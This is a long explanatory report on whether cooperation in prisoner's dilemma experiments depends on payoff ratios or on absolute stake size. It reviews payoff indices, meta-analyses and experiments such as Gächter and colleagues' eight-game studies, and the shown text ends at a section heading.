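# Relative temptation to defect versus absolute stake size in prisoner's dilemmas

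## What do the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma measure?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. The name comes from a story about two accomplices. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor promises each of them freedom for confessing if the other stays silent, and the silent one then serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

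Researchers have run the game as an experiment since 1950, when Dresher and Flood had two economists play it. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recount that trial and note that it and later experiments found cooperation where theory predicted none. If players cared only about their own earnings and met only once, they would defect in every prisoner's dilemma, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Since many people cooperate anyway, the sizes may affect their choices.

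The stakes in a prisoner's dilemma can rise in two ways. An experimenter can multiply every payoff by the same number, so that a game over cents becomes a game over dollars. Or the gain from defecting and the loss from being exploited can grow relative to what cooperation earns. A common summary of the research is that behaviour depends on the ratios between payoffs and not on their absolute size. This report examines whether that is right, both for people in laboratories and for AI developers, whom some researchers model as players tempted to race in a similar game. The summary is hard to assess even before looking at the evidence, because four payoffs yield many ratios and researchers use several of them.

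### Four payoffs and two conditions

Four letters stand for the payoffs, from highest to lowest. T is what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator, R is what each earns when both cooperate, P is what each earns when both defect, and S is what a player earns by cooperating against a defector. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used the following amounts, in an experimental currency, for one of their games:

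| Row player's payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 500 | S = 90 |
| Defect | T = 600 | P = 200 |

The ordering T > R > P > S makes this a dilemma. A player gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (600 instead of 500) or defects (200 instead of 90). But because R is greater than P, both players get more when they both cooperate than when they both defect.

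Researchers often add a second condition, which Rapoport and Chammah imposed in 1965, that 2R must exceed T + S. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that without this condition, two players who meet repeatedly could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every time. In the example, each player earns 690 over two rounds by taking turns and 1,000 by cooperating. T would have to rise to 910 for taking turns to earn as much as cooperating. Embrey and colleagues mention a further restriction that most of the literature has overlooked. The average of T and S should exceed P, so that a player who switches to cooperation always raises the pair's total.

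Many published games break these rules. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. Gächter and colleagues re-examined the 73 games in that collection that people played once or against changing partners, and found that 66 had the strict ordering and only 36 also satisfied the second condition. The "split or steal" final of the television game show *Golden Balls*, which Mengel described on the LSE Business Review blog, is a dilemma only in a loose sense. Two finalists who both choose "split" share the jackpot, a lone stealer takes all of it, and two stealers get nothing. This means that 2R equals T + S, and that P and S are both zero, so a player who expects the other to steal loses nothing by splitting. The game is still a good illustration of temptation without risk.

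### Three incentives

Three differences between the payoffs matter most. The gain from defecting, T − R, is the extra payoff a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, which is 100 in the example. The loss from being exploited, P − S, is the payoff a player loses by cooperating against a defector, here 110. The gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, is 300. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses older names for the two incentives to defect: greed or temptation for T − R, and fear or risk for P − S.

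The weight of each incentive to defect depends on what a player expects the other to do. If a player believes the other will cooperate with probability p, defecting yields an average of p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) more than cooperating. At even odds, this difference is 105. Raising T to 800 while keeping the other payoffs the same almost doubles it, to 205. But for a player who puts the chance of cooperation at one in ten, the same change raises the difference only from 109 to 129, because a defector receives T only if the other player cooperates.

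R − P does not appear in that formula. The cost of cooperating is positive at every p, so a player who cares only about money defects in a single meeting, however much mutual cooperation would pay. R − P can matter only to a player who cares about the joint result or who will meet the other player again.

It also matters which of the two incentives to defect is larger. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) follows the economist Dixit in calling a game offensive when the gain from defecting exceeds the loss from being exploited, and defensive when the loss is larger. The example is barely defensive, and raising T to 800 makes it offensive. In a defensive game, a player gives up less by cooperating the more they trust the other to cooperate, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. Hashidate shows that when players in a defensive game care somewhat about each other's earnings but do not know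 how much the other cares, the same payoffs can support one equilibrium in which everybody cooperates and another in which nobody does.

### From differences to indices

A difference of 100 means little until one knows what to compare it with. Mengel's three indices compare each difference with one of the payoffs in it:

- Temptation index: (T − R)/T
- Risk index: (P − S)/P
- Efficiency index: (R − P)/R

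In an earlier draft with the same main title, Mengel (2015) described risk as the percentage loss from cooperating against a defector, and temptation as the percentage gain from defecting against a cooperator. The description of temptation is slightly imprecise because the index divides the gain by T, the higher payoff. An increase from 500 to 600 is a gain of 20%, but the index is 17%.

Economists who study repeated games mostly take another route. They subtract P from every payoff and then divide by R − P. The example turns into 400, 300, 0 and −110, and then into 1.33, 1, 0 and −0.37. Mutual cooperation is now worth 1 and mutual defection 0, whatever the original currency was. Two numbers remain:

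- Normalised gain: g = (T − R)/(R − P)
- Normalised loss: l = (P − S)/(R − P)

Here g is 0.33 and l is 0.37, so defecting against a cooperator adds a third of what each player gains when both cooperate instead of both defecting. The condition that 2R exceed T + S becomes g < 1 + l, which the example meets because 0.33 is well below 1.37.

Rapoport's K-index, from 1967, combines the four payoffs into one number, (R − P)/(T − S). It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a game more favourable to cooperation. In the example, K is 300/510, or 0.59. Since T − S is the sum of T − R, R − P and P − S, K equals 1/(1 + g + l), so it depends only on the total of g and l, not on how that total divides between them. If T were 650 and S were 140, g would be 0.5 and l would be 0.2. The game would be clearly more tempting and less risky, but K would still be 0.59. Gächter and colleagues cite several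 studies in which people cooperated at different rates in games with the same K.

The table shows what happens to each index when the example changes.

| T, R, P, S | Temptation | Risk | Efficiency | g | l | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| All four times ten: 6000, 5000, 2000, 900 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Only T higher: 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
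| All four plus 200: 800, 700, 400, 290 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| P and S doubled: 600, 500, 400, 180 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.24 |

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change any of the ratios, because the ten cancels. The multiplier is usually written λ. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) explains why game theory predicts that λ has no effect. If the payoffs are utilities, meaning numbers that represent a player's preferences over gambles, multiplying them all by a positive number changes only the units and leaves the preferences, best replies and equilibria the same.

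Experimenters, however, pay in money and cannot observe utilities. Gächter and colleagues state that they make no claim about how their payoffs relate to utility. A player may well treat a difference of 1,000 differently from a difference of 100, for various psychological reasons. Han and colleagues call the invariance "a property of the theory, not of human decision-making". The second row of the table therefore shows only an arithmetic result, and only an experiment can establish whether people behave the same way in both games.

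### Why a show-up fee matters

Adding a constant to every payoff, unlike multiplying by one, changes some of the indices. Suppose the experimenter gives everyone 200 for turning up, and a researcher counts the fee as part of the payoffs. The differences between payoffs stay the same, so g, l and K do too. Mengel's indices shrink because they divide by a payoff, and every payoff is now larger. The risk index falls from 0.55 to 0.28, although nobody's reward for choosing one action over the other has changed.

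Whether to count the participation fee in the payoffs matters little within a single experiment, since everyone gets the same fee, but it can distort a comparison of many studies. Two laboratories might run the identical game with different fees. It isn't obvious whether the fee belongs in the payoffs, because some participants may think about their total earnings for the afternoon and others only about the payoff table. Depending on the choice, researchers could mistake a difference in fees for a difference in risk. Gächter and colleagues suggest using the normalised measures for careful comparisons across studies.

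Mengel's indices also cause problems when payoffs are zero or negative. In the game that Han and colleagues used, players try to minimise their penalties, which can be 0, 2, 6 or 10. Written as payoffs, these are 0, −2, −6 and −10, so calculating the temptation index would require dividing by zero. The normalised measures can still be calculated, with g equal to 0.5, l equal to 1 and K equal to 0.4.

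None of this proves that people respond to g and l. Standard theory favours these measures because adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, just as multiplying every utility by a positive number changes nothing. But a person might think in percentages, in which case Mengel's indices would describe them better. Using data from 15 papers, Dal Bó and Fréchette added the multiplying factor and the constant behind each game's normalisation to their statistical analysis. Neither had a significant effect on opening moves in the first, seventh or fifteenth repeated game that people played. This supports using g and l, though the analysis could have missed a small effect.

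The last row of the table best shows how hard it is to change one incentive at a time. Doubling P and S changes only efficiency under Mengel's indices, but under the normalised measures it triples g and raises l sixfold. It brings g to 1.0 because the gain from mutual cooperation shrinks. Raising T alone to 800 also brings g to 1.0, but the gain from defecting is then 300 rather than 100. Whether a study finds that "temptation matters" or "efficiency matters" therefore depends partly on which denominator the researcher picked, and two studies can describe the same behaviour in conflicting terms.

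### Playing once, playing again, and comparing people

The same four payoffs create different incentives depending on how often two players meet. In a one-shot game they meet once, so the three payoff differences are the only material incentives. Experimenters sometimes have participants play many one-shot games against changing partners. This removes the reason to build trust with a particular partner, but Gächter and colleagues note that people who see the results of each game may still learn from being cheated early on.

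In a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players know which round is the last. Theory predicts that they will defect in every round. In the last round, cooperating can't affect future play, so both defect. Nothing done in the round before can change that, so both defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. In practice, people often cooperate early and defect near the end, which means that the temptation to defect differs between round one and round ten even though the payoff table stays the same.

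In an indefinitely repeated game, players don't know which round will be the last. After each round, a random draw determines whether the game continues, and the chance that it does is called the continuation probability, δ. When δ is 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. Roth and Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. Dal Bó and Fréchette, like much of the literature, use "infinitely repeated" and "indefinite" interchangeably. A player who defects today may lose cooperation for an unknown number of future rounds, so the payoffs have to be considered together with δ.

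Researchers compare sets of payoffs using either a within-subject design, in which each person plays several versions of the game, or a between-subject design, in which each person plays only one. Gächter and colleagues used both designs with the same eight games. In their study, 322 people played all eight, and 1,609 others played one each, roughly 200 per game. The within-subject design needs far fewer people and shows whether the same person chooses differently when a payoff changes. But someone who sees T rise from 600 to 800 while nothing else on the screen changes may react to the contrast, or may guess that the experimenter wants a reaction. Dal Bó and Fréchette worried that playing one version would affect choices in the next, so from studies in which people faced several treatments, they kept only the choices made before the first change.

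A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it covers a much wider range of payoffs than any one experiment could. But it mostly compares different people in different laboratories, where instructions and fees vary along with the payoffs, and the original researchers chose those payoffs for their own reasons.

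## Which payoff differences predict cooperation across published studies?

In the 2018 meta-study, Mengel compared cooperation rates across prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs to learn which payoffs matter. The data came from published studies and from new experiments in the laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The main result is that risk best explains cooperation in one-shot games, while temptation best explains it in finitely repeated games. The one-shot result depends heavily on which games count as prisoner's dilemmas.

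### Risk with strangers, temptation with partners

Mengel's data contain each game's average cooperation rate and its risk, temptation and efficiency indices. She combined one-shot games and games in which people kept changing partners into one set of 73. A regression then estimated how the cooperation rate changes with each index when the other two stay the same.

Gächter and colleagues reproduced this regression, with coefficients of −0.255 for risk, 0.291 for efficiency and 0.003 for temptation. If two games differ only by 0.1 in the risk index, cooperation is about 2.6 percentage points lower in the riskier game. For the example game with payoffs of 600, 500, 200 and 90, the regression predicts about 40% cooperation. Lowering S from 90 to 20 raises the risk index from 0.55 to 0.90 and reduces predicted cooperation to 32%. Raising T from 600 to 800 more than doubles the temptation index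 but barely changes the prediction.

When the same two people play a known number of rounds, temptation best explains why cooperation differs between games. In the 2015 draft, which covered 89 experiments in six countries, Mengel also found that temptation reduced cooperation less in longer games, as one would expect if people cooperate to protect a reputation. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with strangers only if risk was high and temptation low. Perhaps strangers already cooperate fairly often when risk is low, so a fixed partner adds little, while strong temptation reduces cooperation between partners too.

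Women and men cooperated equally often on average, but women cooperated more than the average man when risk was low and less when it was high.

In an article for LSE Business Review, Mengel argued that people usually fail to cooperate because they worry about being the "sucker", not because they are greedy. The effect of risk in one-shot games did not fade as people gained experience. She therefore expected policymakers to achieve more by making cooperation less risky, for example through information campaigns or direct transfers, than by reducing temptation.

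However, the regression includes payoffs but no measure of fear. When P − S is large, a player who expects the other to defect and simply wants more money also has a stronger reason to defect. The argument also relies on one-shot games, whereas colleagues, neighbours and governments usually deal with each other repeatedly. In repeated games, Mengel herself found that temptation mattered most.

### The same data under stricter rules

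Gächter and colleagues reran the one-shot regression after removing games that break the two conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| Games included | Number of games | Risk | Temptation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one-shot or randomly matched games | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) |
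| Only those with T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) |
| Of these 66, those with 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) |
| Of these 66, those with 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) |

Requiring the correct payoff ordering removes only seven games but cuts the risk coefficient by almost half. In some of these games, including the *Golden Balls* final, P equals S, and in two others S is higher than P. The risk index is therefore zero or negative in these games, and they seem to account for much of the original effect. Mengel considers the high cooperation on *Golden Balls* consistent with its low risk.

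In these games, defecting no longer always gives the higher payoff, so high cooperation in them is weak evidence about games in which it does. The result could still be read in Mengel's favour, since removing risk entirely may be what helps people cooperate.

The second condition removes another 30 games, in which a pair earns at least as much in total when one player exploits the other as when both cooperate. If T in the example were 1,000, a defector and a cooperator would earn 1,090 between them, compared with 1,000 for two cooperators. Gächter and colleagues speculate that some people find this unequal outcome appealing because the total is so large. Raising S lowers the risk index but also increases that total, so an effect of efficiency could appear in the regression as an effect of risk.

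Among the 36 games that meet both conditions, the pattern is the opposite of Mengel's. The risk coefficient is close to zero and the temptation coefficient is large. With these coefficients, raising T to 800 in the example would lower predicted cooperation by about 10 percentage points, and reducing S to 20 would lower it by less than 2.

This undermines the claim that risk affects cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and temptation doesn't, but it doesn't establish the opposite. With only 36 games and three indices, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the temptation coefficient runs from about −1.1 to 0.1, so raising T to 800 might do anything from lowering cooperation by 23 points to raising it by 3. The interval for risk runs from about −0.3 to 0.2, so the data are compatible both with no effect of risk and with the full effect Mengel reported (−0.255).

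The risk effect may have shrunk in these 36 games because they are a different type of game or because there are fewer of them. To distinguish these explanations, Gächter and colleagues looked at the other 30 games, where the risk coefficient is about four times as large. They take this as a sign that the type of game matters, but the two coefficients differ by 0.133, with a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could easily produce the gap.

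The temptation coefficients are also odd because they are negative in the group of 36 games and in the group of 30, but slightly positive when all 66 games are combined. The two groups may differ in some other way that hides an effect of temptation in the combined data. Or the change in sign could be due to chance, since the estimates are so noisy.

Efficiency is the only index whose coefficient stays clearly positive throughout, although among the 36 games it is significant only at the 10% level. One explanation is that some players care about the joint result. Gächter and colleagues' own experiments, which vary the indices separately, also show an effect of efficiency.

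Even so, risk and efficiency are hard to separate in data like Mengel's because both indices contain P. Raising P from 200 to 400 while leaving S at 90 lowers the efficiency index from 0.60 to 0.20 and raises the risk index from 0.55 to 0.78. If experimenters often vary P alone, it is hard to tell from a regression which of the two changes made people defect.

The reanalysis leaves out the repeated games, so it neither supports nor weakens Mengel's finding that temptation matters most there.

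### Larger samples, but only one index

Other meta-analyses cover many more studies but use only the K-index, (R − P)/(T − S). K also works for public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared account. Suppose four people get 20 each, and every unit contributed pays 0.4 to each member. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free rider earns 44 and a lone contributor earns 8. K is therefore (32 − 20)/(44 − 8), or 0.33.

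Two of these meta-analyses draw on a collection of 2,636 studies from 1958 to 2017, which Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Cooperation Databank*. The studies included 356,283 participants in 78 societies, and trained coders recorded the design and results of each study.

Yuan and colleagues (2022) used the databank to examine whether Americans had become less cooperative. *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* reports a sample of 511 studies with 63,342 participants. The coefficient for K is 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.76).

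*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) analysed 2,340 average cooperation rates from 229,528 participants, not only Americans. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* gives a coefficient for K of 0.887, with an interval from 0.708 to 1.065. The coefficient rises to 1.129 when the analysis includes only studies where people played with real partners rather than a computer or an imagined person. The two meta-analyses are not independent, since both started from the same 3,026 databank records. It isn't clear why the coefficient in the second meta-analysis is twice as large as in the first.

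Both teams analysed the logit of the cooperation rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate, so their coefficients are not in percentage points. Starting from 50% cooperation, raising K from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise cooperation to about 54% using Yuan and colleagues' estimate and to about 59% using Jin and colleagues' estimate of 0.887.

Gächter and colleagues describe the K-index slope in their own experiments, 0.309, as slightly lower than the 0.44 that Yuan and colleagues found. They seem to have overlooked that the 0.44 is on the logit scale, whereas their own slope refers to the cooperation rate itself. Near 50% cooperation, 0.44 on the logit scale is equivalent to only about 0.11 on the rate, so cooperation rose almost three times as steeply with K in Gächter and colleagues' experiments as in Yuan and colleagues' data.

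K predicts cooperation but leaves most of the variation between studies unexplained. In Jin and colleagues' data, K accounts for 1.8% of the variance, compared with 3.6% for communication between players and 3.4% for sanctions (rewards or punishments for what players did). Even the full model, with all the study features they considered, explains only about 12.5%. A machine-learning method that can pick up curved relationships and combinations of features ranked K among the most important predictors but did not explain much more of the variance.

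Payoffs also seem to matter less when people can talk to each other. The coefficient of 0.887 is for games without communication, and it drops to about 0.19 with communication. This also means that talking increases cooperation most when the payoffs are least favourable to it. A separate analysis of 79 within-study comparisons shows the same pattern, although the estimate from studies with real partners is too imprecise to confirm it.

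Jin and colleagues also pooled 74 comparisons from 43 studies that varied the degree of conflict between players' interests. Greater conflict lowered cooperation by about half a standard deviation. This is better evidence that payoffs cause the difference, because the two games in each comparison come from the same study. But the effect in a new study could plausibly range from a fall of 1.37 standard deviations to a rise of 0.39. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, possibly because small studies with weak results are less likely to be published.

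None of this helps to decide between risk and temptation, because K does not separate them. The within-study comparisons have a similar limitation, because the databank labels conflict only as high or low, without specifying which of T, R, P and S the experimenters changed.

### What about the amount of money?

These meta-analyses do not test the amount of money alongside the K-index. Yuan and colleagues recorded whether people played for money, for other rewards such as sweets or school supplies, or for hypothetical payoffs. Cooperation was about the same with money as with hypothetical payoffs (a difference of 0.13 on the logit scale, standard error 0.11).

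Jin and colleagues recorded whether participants' decisions earned them anything, what kind of reward it was, and whether there was a show-up fee, but none of these clearly predicted cooperation across studies. In 32 comparisons within studies, people cooperated slightly more for real rewards than for hypothetical ones, by 0.15 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The corresponding figure for a show-up fee was 0.20, from just seven studies.

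This coding distinguishes paid games from unpaid ones, but it does not distinguish a game played for ten cents from one played for a hundred dollars. K does not capture the amount either. In the public goods example, K would still be 0.33 if each person received 2,000 instead of 20.

The meta-analyses therefore support the claim that payoff ratios matter, but they don't test whether absolute amounts do. To test that, researchers would need to include the amount in the regression alongside the ratios, as Dal Bó and Fréchette did for indefinitely repeated games. They would also have to decide how to compare a dollar in 1965 with a dollar in 2015, or a student's hourly wage in one country with that in another.

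### Differences between laboratories

Even in a large sample, researchers chose the payoffs to suit their own questions. A researcher who wants to show that punishment promotes cooperation might pick payoffs that make cooperation difficult, to leave room for improvement. If that researcher also writes instructions that make participants suspicious, the effect of the instructions could appear in a regression as an effect of the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues raise this objection to Mengel's data.

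In the databank, studies with psychology students had slightly more favourable payoffs than studies with economics students. They were also more likely to let participants talk and to deceive them. Older American studies tended to have a higher K than recent ones. But all the correlations with K are weak, at 0.15 or less, and the other recorded features together account for very little of the variation in K, so controlling for them should work fairly well.

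The country where a study took place also seems to matter little. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,506 studies from 70 societies and, after controlling for ten features of the studies, found very little difference in cooperation between societies. Gächter and colleagues list it among the meta-analyses that use the K-index, but its purpose was to compare societies rather than payoffs.

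Study features that were not recorded are harder to account for. The databank team dropped one feature, whether participants learned what others had done after each round, because coders disagreed about it too often. But this kind of feedback affected cooperation in all three experiments with changing partners and changing payoffs that Gächter and colleagues reviewed. Mengel's one-shot regression is more vulnerable to omitted variables than the databank analyses, because it controls only for the three payoff indices.

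## What happens when experimenters change one incentive at a time?

Experimenters can avoid the problems of comparing different laboratories by varying the payoffs within a single study, but they can't always change one incentive without changing another. Raising T changes only the gain from defecting, T − R, and lowering S changes only the loss from being exploited, P − S. Most of the early experiments changed R or P, which always affects two incentives at once. Changing R affects the gain from defecting and the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, while changing P affects the gain from mutual cooperation and the loss from being exploited.

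### Early experiments and what they mixed together

The simplest of these experiments is in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016). Each of 348 people in California made a single choice for real money. T was always $7, P $2 and S $1, while R was $3, $4, $5 or $6 depending on the session. After choosing, participants guessed what percentage of the others had cooperated and earned $3 if they were within five percentage points. Another 199 people made the same guess without playing.

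| R | Temptation | Efficiency | g | l | Cooperation | Players' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 23% | 32% | 46% |
| $4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| $5 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| $6 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Cooperation rises a lot as R increases, and participants couldn't have been reacting to a contrast between games, since each saw only one. The paper's title attributes the rise to the social surplus (what the pair gains by cooperating), but temptation explains the data just as well, because raising R increases the reward for cooperating and reduces the temptation to defect by the same number of dollars. The two games with the lowest R also fail the condition that 2R exceed T + S, so part of the increase might come from meeting that condition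 in the other games.

*When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2016) varied P, the payoff for mutual defection. Each participant played 11 games without learning any results in between, and cooperation fell as P rose. A higher P both increases the loss from being exploited and reduces the gain from mutual cooperation, so either change could explain the fall.

Two other teams compared "greed", (T − R)/(T − S), with "fear", (P − S)/(T − S). Together with the K-index, (R − P)/(T − S), these always add up to 1. In *Dilemma games*, Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2001) kept T and S fixed, varied R and P over six games, and found that greed and fear had similar effects. But we would expect the same result if people cared about neither and looked only at R − P. With T and S fixed, lowering R by 50, which raises greed, reduces R − P by the same amount as raising P by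 50, which raises fear.

The best of these early designs is in *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001). It kept R and P fixed and used a high and a low value of T and of S. Because R − P never changes, this separates temptation (greed) from risk (fear) whichever index is used. Greed had a larger effect than fear. But participants saw the result after every game, so being cheated when T was high may have made them defect later when T was low. People who had coordinated successfully in an earlier, different game also cooperated more, so past experience did affect their choices.

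In *Game Relativity*, Vlaev and Chater also gave players feedback between games. Cooperation rose with the K-index, which doesn't separate the incentives. Their main finding, though, was that players' choices also depended on which games they had played before.

### Fifteen games with large differences

In a preliminary experiment by Gächter and colleagues, 62 Nottingham students each played 15 games in random order. They saw no results until the end and received the payoff from one randomly chosen game. Cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%. A rise of 0.1 in the efficiency index increased cooperation by 4.0 percentage points, and neither risk nor temptation had a statistically significant effect.

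Worry about being exploited could also explain the efficiency result. All seven comparisons that change only the efficiency index also change how much a player loses by cooperating, rather than defecting, against a defector. In the most striking comparison, T was £12, R was £10.80 and S was zero, and cooperation fell from 77% to 44% when P rose from 20p to £8. The risk index is 1 in both games, because (P − S)/P is always 1 when S is zero. Yet against a defector, cooperating earned 20p less than defecting in one game and £8 less in the other.

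Lowering S, the sucker's payoff, avoids this because it doesn't change R − P. With T at £12, R at £10.80 and P at £4.80, cooperation was 65% when S was £4.60, 68% when it was £2.40, and 55% when it was zero. In a similar set of games with a lower R, cooperation rose slightly as S fell. So there's no consistent sign that people cooperate less when only S falls.

The students also played three games from a 2003 study by Simpson, who wanted to know whether men defect from greed and women from fear. Together, the three games compare temptation with risk quite directly, although Gächter and colleagues used two of them only for robustness checks because those two break the usual conditions. In each game, R − P is £2, and the gain from defecting and the loss from being exploited add up to £4, so K is always 0.33.

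| T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting | Loss from being exploited | Cooperation, Nottingham | Cooperation, Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8, £4, £2, £2 | £4 | £0 | 47% | 44% |
| £8, £6, £4, £2 | £2 | £2 | 56% | 45% |
| £8, £8, £6, £2 | £0 | £4 | 63% | 59% |

Simpson's own payoffs were half as large. Cooperation was highest when the whole incentive to defect came from risk and lowest when it all came from temptation. This fits Ahn and colleagues' result, but R and P also rise from one row to the next, and the sample was small (62 people).

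*Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* raises a good objection to such comparisons. In the game in the last row, a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, so cooperators may have little reason to fear the £4 loss from being exploited. A redesigned game, in which the two players had different payoffs and the risk of exploitation was real, did produce evidence that players defected out of fear. Mantilla (2012), in *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, also used games with asymmetric outcomes and found that fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed did. The finding that greed outweighs fear may therefore hold only when both players are in the same position.

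### Eight games, two designs

In their main studies, Gächter and colleagues kept R at 500 and gave each of Mengel's three indices a low and a high value. The combinations make eight games, so each index can change while the other two stay the same. The last three columns show how many people cooperated. "Online" refers to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Temptation | Risk | Efficiency | g | l | Students, all eight games | Online, all eight games | Online, one game each |
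|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 5 | 600, 500, 400, 180 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
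| 6 | 600, 500, 400, 40 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.60 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 7 | 800, 500, 400, 180 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 2.20 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 8 | 800, 500, 400, 40 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

In Study 1, 162 students and 160 online workers each played all eight games. They answered questions about the payoffs before each choice, chose between options neutrally labeled A and B, and estimated how likely the other person was to cooperate. They learned no results until the end, when the computer picked one game for payment. About a quarter of the online workers dropped out. In Study 2, another 1,609 online workers played one game each, bringing the total across the three experiments to 1,993.

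Each index distinguishes four pairs of games. Averaging over the four pairs gives roughly these changes in cooperation, in percentage points:

| What changes | Students, all eight games | Online, all eight games | Online, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation rises from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Risk rises from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Efficiency rises from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

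When people played all eight games, temptation affected cooperation, but risk had no clear effect. In the regressions, a rise of 0.1 in the temptation index reduced cooperation by 4.1 points among students and 5.1 among online workers. The same rise in the efficiency index increased it by 2.5 and 1.5 points. These estimates don't show which incentive is stronger, because a change of 0.1 on one index isn't comparable to 0.1 on the other. The experiment varied efficiency by 0.4 and temptation by only 0.21, and among students the full change in efficiency had a slightly larger effect than the full change in temptation.

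When people played only one game, temptation had no detectable average effect, and efficiency was the only index that clearly mattered. The study was large and preregistered, so this result is hard to dismiss as chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of changing temptation runs from a fall in cooperation of about 5 points to a rise of about 4, which excludes effects as large as those in Study 1 but not a modest one. Risk may also matter, since both estimates of its effect in Study 1 are negative and the student data are compatible with a fall of up to 7 or 8 points.

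In Study 2, efficiency also seemed to matter more when temptation was low, which the averages don't show. Raising efficiency increased cooperation by 14 points in both pairs of games with low temptation, but by 3 and 0 points in the pairs with high temptation. By a rough calculation, this difference is about two and a half standard errors, so it may well be real, although nobody predicted it. Raising temptation lowered cooperation by 2 and 11 points when efficiency was high, but raised it by 9 and 3 points when efficiency was low. These increases are hard to explain. Still, a better summary of Study 2 than "only efficiency matters" might be that people cooperated more when efficiency was high and temptation was low, and that improving only one of the two did little.

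### How the conclusion changed

Before Study 2, the same research project pointed to a different policy. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020) concluded that temptation had the largest effect and that curbing it was the most important way to improve cooperation. It described efficiency's effect as relatively small and working only through people's beliefs about each other. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) added the 15-game experiment and reported that temptation reduced cooperation in both experiments, but called the evidence from the 15 games only suggestive.

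In the 2024 version, published in the *European Economic Review*, Gächter and colleagues recommend increasing the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and the abstract doesn't mention temptation as a finding. The within-subject result still held, but it was weaker evidence once it failed to appear in a design without comparisons. Someone who had read only the 2020 draft would have taken nearly the opposite advice from it, which is a reason to be careful with any single experiment on this subject, including the latest one.

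### Does "only efficiency matters" mean that ratios don't?

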